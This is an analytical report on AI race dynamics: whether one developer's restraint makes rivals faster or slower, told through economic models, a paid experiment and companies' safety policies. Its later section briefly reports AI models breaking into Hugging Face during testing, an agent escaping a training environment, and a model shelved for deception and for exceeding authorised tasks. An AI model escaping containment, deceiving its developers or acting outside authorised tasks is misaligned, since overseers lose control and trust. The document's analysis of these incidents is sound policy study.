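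K3's weakness is poor evidence of copying, since a model Moonshot built entirely by itself might also be good at ordinary tasks and bad at the hardest ones. Records of accounts sending huge numbers of questions to Claude would be more convincing, as would odd mistakes that the two models share. Timing would also help, because nobody can distil a model without getting answers from it, so a copied skill should appear only after the original becomes available. If copying is how Chinese developers keep up, withholding a model should slow them down, which would make G negative.

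GLM-5.3 is the best candidate for a reaction to being shut out. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai presented it as a challenge to the restricted access to Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools as well. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model on particular kinds of task. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise hacking in controlled environments. The company could have decided to do that after April, so the timing is consistent with a reaction.

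But a statement at a product launch is also advertising, and Z.ai was interested in this area earlier. It released GLM-5.1, the model whose hacking skills impressed Lebovic, on 7 April, the same day that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai had therefore given GLM-5.1 those skills before Anthropic shut anybody out. According to Pogorelec, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3's results followed a progression it had seen in closed models since GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That looks more like ordinary progress, or copying, than a sudden change of direction.

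Z.ai's records could show whether it moved staff or computing power to hacking after 7 April because it was shut out of Mythos. Outsiders could instead compare how fast Chinese models improved at different skills. If being shut out drove the work, the models should have improved faster after April at hacking than at skills nobody withheld, such as mathematics. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the leading models on hacking than overall, which would fit that pattern, but without the same comparison for Z.ai's earlier models, nobody can tell whether the difference was new.

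Even a clear change after April might have come from the announcement rather than the restriction. Anthropic told the whole industry that a model could do these things and that large companies badly wanted one. Rivals would have learned the same from an ordinary release, and could also have collected the model's answers. To blame the restriction, critics would have to show that rivals built more, or built sooner, than they would have after an ordinary release.

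The people who copied GPT-2 and GPT-3 come closest to meeting that test, because they would have had little reason to do the work if OpenAI had published the weights. But publication would have given everyone the original straight away, so the replicas did not make the capability available any sooner than publication would have. A replication project could still do harm in the long run if it creates a team that goes on to build more dangerous models than the one it set out to copy. EleutherAI did continue beyond its original aim and train more models, though it has mostly used them for research, including safety research.

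## What models and experiments say about rivals' responses

When one developer holds back, its rivals may speed up, slow down or carry on unchanged. Their response largely determines G, which in the first section's formula stands for the harm from what others build because of the restraint. Economists have modeled what rivals would do under various assumptions, and two researchers have paid people to play a small race against each other. Most of the models concern a catastrophe that would ruin the developers too, so only some of their results apply to malicious use.

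### A race that only the winner's care can make safe

Later work often builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e measures enmity between teams. When e equals 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

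Suppose n teams compete and none knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s·e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, and the team wins with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, so s·e/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

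Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add to the danger, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is unlikely to beat many others. When μ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, is 8, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 1.6% with five.

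Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team follows the same strategy, so they don't ask what happens if one team refuses to cut corners, but the answer for two teams follows from their other assumptions. Suppose that μ and e are both 1 and that nobody knows anyone's skill. Each team would normally choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50%. If one team publicly commits to s = 1, its rival does best by raising its own safety to about 0.82. The rival then wins two races in three, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12%. If the rival stayed at 0.5, it would win seven races in eight, and the chance of disaster would fall only to 44%.

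Most of the benefit comes from the rival taking more care, because it will probably win anyway and a disaster would cost it the prize. The careful team therefore usually loses, but the world is still much safer. People who hold the displacement view would object that both teams here fear disaster equally, whereas they expect the developers who stay in a race to fear it less. The benefit also depends on the rival believing the careful team's commitment.

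### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how strongly a race discourages delay. In the model, three labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses a fixed share to use for making its models more capable. Going slower gives the safety research more time to reduce later dangers, but it also means living longer with systems that are already dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership.

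Gan measures danger as a hazard that adds up over time. A total hazard of 0.12, for example, means a chance of catastrophe of about 11%. Let V be the hazard that the industry avoids if every lab takes one month longer. A single lab decides whether to accept a month's delay as follows:

1. With N labs, each accounts for an equal share of the hazard, so the delay removes V/N.
2. The delay costs the lab r, the monthly discount rate, because its payoff arrives later.
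3. The delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize. If the labs are level, this costs it κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected payoff. Here κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB).

The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The first term is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%, and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%, so a racing lab accepts a delay only if V is at least 8.25% a month. Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together, so none loses ground in the contest for the prize, and they weigh the whole hazard. They therefore accept the delay if V is at least r, or 0.25%. A racing lab requires 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay.

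In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A lab acting alone would delay by a month only if doing so cut that chance by at least about 0.7 percentage points, so the same delay by all three labs would have to cut it by about two points. Under a common rule, the labs would accept a shared delay that cut the chance of catastrophe by less than a tenth of a point.

The racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months. The common rule that is best for the labs cuts this share to 0.06%. They then take 69 months to finish, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. Few governments would impose so drastic a rule. If the rule can delay the labs by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%.

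These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured κ. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research and chose κ to match. With that value, a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time. The 8.3% therefore shows how strong the incentive to race would have to be to produce the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, the figure falls to 1.7% a month. If the chance is below about 12%, no κ fits, because impatience and the shared hazard alone would make the labs go faster than assumed.

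### Whether rivals speed up or slow down

When one lab slows down, each of the others becomes more likely to win the prize. In Gan's model, a lab with probability p of winning raises its expected payoff by a proportion κ × Πp(1 − p)/(B + Πp) if it arrives a month earlier. As p rises from one third towards a half, the numerator grows because a head start makes more difference in a close contest. The denominator also grows, because a lab that is likely to win already expects a large payoff, which a catastrophe would destroy.

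Which effect is larger depends on how large the prize is relative to the stake B, the value a lab keeps whoever wins. The table shows the value to a lab of arriving a month earlier, as a percentage of its expected payoff, when κ is 0.075.

| Prize divided by stake (Π/B) | p = one third | p = 40% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71% | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 3 | 2.50% | 2.45% | 2.25% |
| 6 | 3.33% | 3.18% | 2.81% |

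When one lab holds back and the prize is small, speed becomes slightly more valuable to the others, so they speed up. If the prize is large, they slow down to protect what they now expect to win. For N evenly matched labs, Gan shows that rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. The threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five. With two labs, the second therefore always slows down when the first does, but with many labs, rivals slow down only if the prize is very large.

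This goes against the usual intuition that rivals will exploit restraint more eagerly when the prize is richer. A rich prize does make everyone race harder to begin with, but if one competitor eases off, the others have more to lose from a catastrophe.

Gan's main case has three labs and a prize three times the stake, exactly at the threshold, so rivals ignore a very small change. They do respond to larger ones:

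| One lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all labs did the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

When one lab restrains itself, the effect is 27–30% of what it would be if the same restraint bound every lab. Gan rightly calls this much less than the effect of a common rule, but it is also close to what one might expect from one lab in three.

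Little of this drop in risk comes from the rivals' response. On Gan's figures, if one lab cut its research to 0.06% and the others stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 61%. The rivals' slowdown accounts for the last four points of the drop. Even if both rivals raised their share to 95%, the most the model allows, the chance would be about 68%. In this case, one lab's restraint can't raise the chance of catastrophe, however its rivals respond.

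But that follows from Gan's assumption that each lab is responsible for a third of the danger. If the danger comes mainly from whichever lab is furthest ahead, slowing down a restrained lab does little to reduce it. The model also leaves out the main ways critics think restraint could backfire. In the model, the restrained lab's engineers, investors and customers never move to a rival, and every lab is equally careful about safety.

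Extra safety research has a similar drawback in the model, because it makes speed less dangerous. When Gan made safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe at the old speed fell from 75% to 63%. The labs then raised their research share from 50% to 61%, which brought the chance back up to 66%. So if a careful developer shares its safety research, its rivals may use part of the benefit to go faster, though in this example most of the safety gain remains.

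### More developers or fewer

Most models predict that if a careful developer leaves the race, the remaining developers will race less because there are fewer of them. Gan finds that when the prize is three times the stake, a racing lab demands 5.0% a month in an industry of two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. The share of computing power that labs devote to capability research rises from 11% with two labs to 50% with three and the maximum of 95% with four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four.

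For that comparison, Gan assumes the total danger at a given speed stays the same however many labs share it. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may spend less on speed as their number grows, but the total risk still rose with every lab Gan added, up to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting an industry among more firms raises the danger. Their firms divide a limited budget between speed and safety, and with more competition they spend more on speed and less on safety. Above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though each expects success to leave it worse off. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

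According to the same article, a firm in this model can improve matters by convincingly committing to caution, because its competitors should then slow down too. The three economists also see merit in a government project that puts safety first, since private developers might become more cautious in response. This is more hopeful for a careful developer than Gan's result, because its rivals' response helps it. But the commitment has to be convincing. Anthropic's old promise to pause had an exception for reckless rivals, and Williams and Freund never expected the company to pause.

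Models differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studied a contest in which everyone dies if the players' unsafe activity passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional players make everyone less reckless, presumably because each has a smaller chance of winning. Polborn also found that the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. If that's right, nothing might change when a careful developer leaves, because those levels never depended on that developer.

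The two results are compatible because Polborn's players choose how much of a dangerous activity to carry out, while the firms in the later paper divide a fixed budget. Together they show that the number of competitors alone is not enough to infer the effect of one developer's exit. Where having fewer developers does make the race calmer, it also leaves fewer organisations in control of the technology, which is a drawback for anyone worried about concentration.

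### What rivals can see

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and the danger then grows with the gap. A follower's progress adds no danger until it takes the lead, so a firm that stops without affecting the leader doesn't reduce the risk.

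When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, they will not race forever, because even a firm whose rival never slows down would gain from a short pause. Between those levels, either racing or pacing (advancing only as fast as safety research) can sustain itself. As in the stag hunt, the firms can get stuck in the worse outcome, but here they can react to each other as they go.

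Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the firm slightly ahead slows down to the pace of safety research while the other catches up. If the follower then also slows down, both stay safe permanently. If it keeps racing, the leader has to resume racing without its lead. Measured against its initial profits, the leader gets 0.340 from this failed attempt and 0.345 from racing throughout. Two firms that are level and stay within the safe limit permanently would each get 0.40. The leader therefore loses little if the attempt fails and gains much more if it works, but it still won't try if it is certain of failure.

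The firms' willingness to hold back depends on how quickly each would notice if the other stopped. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms keep new models secret for a time, pacing became harder to sustain, because a firm that stopped holding back could build a larger lead before its rival reacted. Pacing survives any delay in detection if the danger is high enough, but only short delays if the danger is intermediate. Secrecy is a real obstacle because outsiders can't see what AI companies have built but not released, as Epoch AI pointed out when measuring the gap between open and closed models.

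In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race always ends at a limited level of danger. If they find out slowly, each prefers to stop second, and they may race until disaster strikes. If each firm thinks it too likely that the other would never stop, neither stops. Faster monitoring can even do harm at first, because each firm then loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

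Armstrong and colleagues find that information usually makes a race more dangerous, which seems to conflict with these results, but the information in their model is of a different kind. Their teams learn how skilled their rivals are, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models learn whether their rivals are holding back. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, and one that learns it is far ahead can take more care. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) likewise finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it told its rivals both how capable the model was and that the public could not have it. Based on this research, the first fact could have sped rivals up and the second could have slowed them down.

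Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about capability. No lab can then win the prize by moving faster than the others. Each lab's research also brings forward everyone's arrival and raises everyone's danger in the same proportion, so each lab weighs the whole danger against its own impatience. A lab then accepts a month's delay if V ≥ r, the same condition as under a common rule, and the labs slow down voluntarily.

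Gan says that real releases fall short of this. They come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish. Releasing the weights of a finished model also differs from publishing research as it happens, because the developer can work in secret on the next model. Full publication would be a poor way to prevent malicious use, because it would remove the reward for getting ahead by giving everyone, including criminals and hostile governments, the same knowledge.

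### Loss of control and malicious use

The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI, which would destroy the labs themselves. Fraud and ransomware mostly harm people outside the labs, so they give a selfish lab far less reason to slow down.

Suppose the model is changed so that incidents recur and each destroys only a tenth of the labs' value. Every lab then gives the hazard a tenth as much weight, and a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if V is at least 83% a month. If the labs chose a common rule for their own profit, it would be weaker too, because they would agree to slow down only if V reached 2.5%. So when harms fall mainly on outsiders, developers have less reason to follow a rival's restraint, and even an agreement among all of them may give too little protection.

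Some malicious uses of AI would also ruin its developers. In a footnote to *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the disaster they model could be bad actors using AI to build a deadly pathogen. RAND's model of a race between countries includes the risk that non-experts will misuse AI to create weapons of mass destruction, but RAND still finds that countries' incentives favour acceleration.

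Competition may encourage businesses to guard against everyday AI failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing businesses, such as travel agencies, that all use the same AI provider. It covers failures such as offensive language, bad advice and help with misconduct, but not catastrophes. Each business faces fines or a damaged reputation for its own safety failures, and competition leads it to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The AI provider, which faces no direct penalty for accidents in this model, may spend too little. If the model is right, a safeguard that business customers value could spread without an agreement among developers. But ransomware victims aren't customers of the company that supplies the attacker's AI, so this pressure doesn't help them much.

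### A race between paid participants

People may not behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them, each playing a technology company. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

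A player who had chosen Unsafe and won or tied the race could lose all earnings from it to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Even at 90%, an occasional Unsafe choice was tempting. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the other player always chooses Safe. A player who does the same earns 9 units along the way and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize with a 10% risk of a setback, which raises their expected earnings to about 99.

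Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the shares were almost identical, at 56.4% and 55.8%. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict their behaviour in the race, but it didn't. They added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time.

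In an unplanned analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 participants, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high when the opponent had just chosen it. A player with an otherwise even chance of choosing Unsafe would therefore choose it about 70% of the time. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

The paper's title emphasizes falling behind more than the results justify. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. The effect of the opponent's last choice is better supported, although it was smaller and narrowly missed significance in the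 type of regression that the researchers had planned in advance.

Unplanned analyses often produce patterns that don't recur, so another team should repeat the experiment with these predictions registered in advance. The design also can't show that one player's choice caused the other's, because both choices depended on earlier events in the race. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas malicious use mostly hurts people outside the race. Participants also played for only a few pounds and, unlike AI developers, didn't have to answer to investors, safety staff or a government.

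Still, imitation is a plausible explanation, and if an Unsafe choice tends to provoke another, a Safe choice may also make the rival more likely to choose Safe next. In a computer simulation based on the game, Fernández Domingos and Han compared players who always chose the same option with players who copied their opponent's last choice. When the maximum risk was 90% and the most successful strategies had a strong tendency to spread, the best strategy was to start with Safe and then copy. At 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. The simulation matched the real participants best when the researchers added a lot of random behaviour, so it is only a rough guide to what people do.

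### A careful developer that falls behind

A developer that holds back may have to accept second or third place for years. If the experiment's result about falling behind holds up, the developer may then cut corners to catch up, undoing its earlier restraint. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause while it was still one of the leaders, mainly because of what it expected to happen if it fell behind.

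The models disagree about how the new leader would respond when a careful developer drops back. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team can see the others' skill, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. So if a careful developer in second place falls visibly further behind, the leader takes more care. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3, and a lead of 0.8 gives 0.8.

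In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the follower should race to catch up. The leader may pause while the follower closes the gap, though it gives up profits and part of its lead. If the follower slows down instead, the leader has less reason to wait. This supports Anthropic's view that a careful developer should stay near the front, but only if the leader is willing to pause and the developer itself slows down once it has caught up.

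The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' race ends when somebody wins, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms compete indefinitely. If the leader believes that the first powerful AI will end the competition, it has no reason to wait for anyone, and a distant follower threatens it less than a close one. If it expects years of competition, it may prefer a rival that will slow down with it.

A developer that falls behind its rivals is more likely to keep its safeguards if dropping them would not help it catch up. A promise to pause training becomes a greater burden the further behind the developer falls, whereas screening for requests about biological weapons is about the same burden in third place as in first.

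## What developers have done when rivals held back or pressed ahead

The models in the previous section differ on whether one developer's restraint makes its rivals more careful. Since 2023, AI companies have copied one another's safety policies, written exceptions into them, paused training and shelved a model weeks before its planned release. Although the sample is small and most of these acts have several possible explanations, the companies had far more at stake than people playing a game for £2.

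### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. In May 2024 Google DeepMind became the third of the leading AI companies to adopt such a framework, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version. That month sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish similar frameworks, and four more joined later. By March 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

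OpenAI's framework came three months after Anthropic's policy and well before the Seoul pledge. Anthropic's example is the obvious explanation, but the British government was also encouraging such policies that autumn, and OpenAI itself cited its experience of releasing models gradually and the approach of AGI. A footnote to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework and the British government's guidance as part of the discussion behind it.

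Governments probably prompted most of the later frameworks. Only three leading companies had one by the end of May 2024, and nine more published theirs in the ten months after the Seoul pledge. The pledge was voluntary, though, and at least eight of the twenty companies that made it had not published one by March 2025. Legislation has since given companies another reason to publish. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to explain how its practices fit California's transparency law and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

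Having a safety framework does not necessarily make a developer more careful. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies and gave seven of them 0% on involving internal auditors. It also found that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded in September 2026 that its new model Astra had crossed its framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so the framework required OpenAI to give it stronger safeguards. If Anthropic's example helped bring about OpenAI's framework in 2023, then restraint spread to a rival, although the framework took three years to matter and OpenAI might have adopted something similar anyway.

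### Promises that depend on rivals

When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, arguing that less careful rivals would carry on, it made three narrower promises that depend on what those rivals do. These promises are in an appendix to version 3.4 of its policy.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
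| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed those competitors' protections, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Suppose that Anthropic has two close competitors, one careful and one reckless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it is not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all safe. One reckless company is therefore enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the careful ones. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but does not commit to doing so.

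The two promises to delay also have little to do with most malicious use. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable only if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that could break into banks would trigger neither promise unless it also met one of these conditions. The safeguards against chemical and biological weapons apply regardless of what rivals do, but none of the policy's four danger thresholds is about hacking.

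OpenAI has had a more direct clause since April 2025, which lets it adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed, and it would have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. The clause may not last, because eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was preparing a new version of the framework.

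Google DeepMind considers rivals' conduct when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. It reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk of misuse if similar models are already public with few safeguards. It may also accept weaker protection against theft of a model's weights if that matches how others protect similar models. Unlike OpenAI, it does not promise to announce when such a comparison has changed its decision. Google lists rivals' safeguards as a factor in releasing models that criminals could misuse, but not in releasing models that could automate AI research. Anthropic's promises to delay, by contrast, concern automated research.

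Williams and Freund worried that other companies would copy Anthropic's retreat. Google did not do so immediately. In April 2026, less than two months after Anthropic's change, it published the current version of its framework, which raised the recommended security for models with dangerous misuse capabilities and added measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Google may have drafted most of this version before Anthropic's announcement, so it is weak evidence that companies will keep their restrictions when a rival loosens its own.

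### How conditional promises could hold or unravel

In a stag hunt, each side is willing to hold back if it expects the other to. A company that promises to match careful rivals makes it safer for them to be careful. A rival tempted to cut corners also knows that the others may do the same, leaving it with more danger and no advantage. In the computer simulation based on the paid race, the best strategy when the risk was high was to start with the safe choice and then copy the opponent.

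Anthropic's promise to match its competitors applies only once Anthropic has strong evidence that every close competitor can make the case for safety, so it doesn't commit the company to acting first. If all the leading companies adopted the same promise, each could wait for the others, and all of them could race without breaking it.

The evidence may also be hard to get. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, all careful, and each has an 80% chance of being able to prove that it is. If those chances are independent, the probability that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, or 41%. More often than not, Anthropic would have no obligation to match them, even though all four were careful.

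Companies have a reason to hide the evidence their rivals would need to check an assessment themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let the outside evaluators publish their main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The redactions may well have been sensible, but they mean that a competitor has to trust METR's judgement.

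Anthropic has proposed a partial remedy in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of the company's research AI carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access like that of its own risk staff. The figures on computing power are especially useful because, in Gan's model, a lab decides how fast to race by choosing how to divide that power. If every company published these figures and outsiders checked them, rivals could notice a broken promise sooner.

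Clauses like those of OpenAI and Google could fail in a different way. They rest on the assumption that removing a safeguard adds little harm when a dangerous substitute exists, which is true only if most blocked users would switch to it. In the first section's example, if half of the blocked users switch to a rival's unprotected model that is equally harmful and available to everyone, dropping the safeguard still adds 300 units of harm.

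Small adjustments can also add up. If a company dismisses a 5% increase in risk as too small to matter each time it responds to a rival's release, ten such responses raise the risk by 63%. Open-weight developers make such releases regularly. Under a clause like this, a closed developer could in principle relax its safeguards on each capability a few months after introducing them. OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Google's and should slow this down, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

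### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI has held back several times since August 2026, although its rivals have not. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company was worried because one of its unreleased models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a hacking test, and because early evidence suggested that Astra might cross the Critical threshold.

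Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's extra monitoring adds about 20% to its use of computing power. Scott Alexander had estimated that safety rules would add at most 2% overhead for a company and shorten the American lead by three to six days. By the same method, a 20% overhead on all of OpenAI's work would shorten the lead by one to two months, though the 20% may apply to only part of that work.

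OpenAI paused again in September, after an AI agent escaped from the company's closed training environment. This time it stopped training and testing its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run.

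The same day, news came that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters relayed a report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

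Rivals went on releasing models. The dates below come from the companies, The Next Web and Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently.

| Date in 2026 | Release by a rival |
|---|---|
| 12 October | Meta's Muse Wonder |
| 23 October | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 28 October | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users |
| 9 November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
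| 18 November | Google's Gemini 4 Neon |

So OpenAI's restraint did not persuade its rivals to stop. But the releases don't show that anyone exploited it. The companies must have begun work on at least the October models before they knew that OpenAI would have nothing to release that month. A rival could still have brought a launch forward or moved staff to take advantage of the gap, but outsiders couldn't tell without seeing its internal plans.

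Shelving the flawed model does not seem to have put OpenAI far behind. It released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and Artificial Analysis ranked Astra in the top two that month, alongside Fable 5.2 and ahead of Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI may have lost customers in the meantime, but it was near the top again within two months. This counts against the fear that any pause makes a developer lose its place among the leaders, though a year-long pause would be a much harder test.

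OpenAI also had business reasons for its decision. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and the company had just had two embarrassing escapes. The tests assessed the model's own behaviour, so a company might shelve a model that failed them and still release one that criminals find useful. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases.

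### What Moonshot took out

To limit misuse, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

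The loss could matter more in a long attack than the scores suggest. If an attack had five steps and a model's score were its chance of completing each one, the full version would complete the whole attack 61% of the time, the released version 35% and the predecessor 0.4%. The removal would nearly halve the success rate, but the released version would still be almost ninety times as likely to succeed as the predecessor. AISI's finding that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated networks also suggests that considerable skill remained.

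If anyone can download a model's weights, a user can easily train away its refusals, but should need more material and effort to teach it what was removed from its training data. Removing the data therefore gives some protection, even if a well-funded attacker could reverse some of the effect.

Moonshot took some care, even though people who predict that careless developers will take over usually have companies like it in mind. But there is no sign that another company's restraint was the cause. Moonshot may have wanted to reassure foreign customers, avoid trouble with Chinese regulators, or weaken the case for an American ban on Chinese models. It may also have simply thought the model too dangerous.

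### An accord and a proposal for shared limits

On 29 September, the chip designer Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, they committed to four layers of safety controls and audits, but the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

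The audits could do more against malicious use than a speed limit, because an auditor can check whether safeguards work. They might also provide the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's conditional promises require, if the auditors share what they find. So far, restraint has spread mainly as promises, and no Chinese developer signed the accord. Pressure from the White House explains the signatures at least as well as the companies' example to one another. The administration had already restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June, which gave AI companies good reason to sign.

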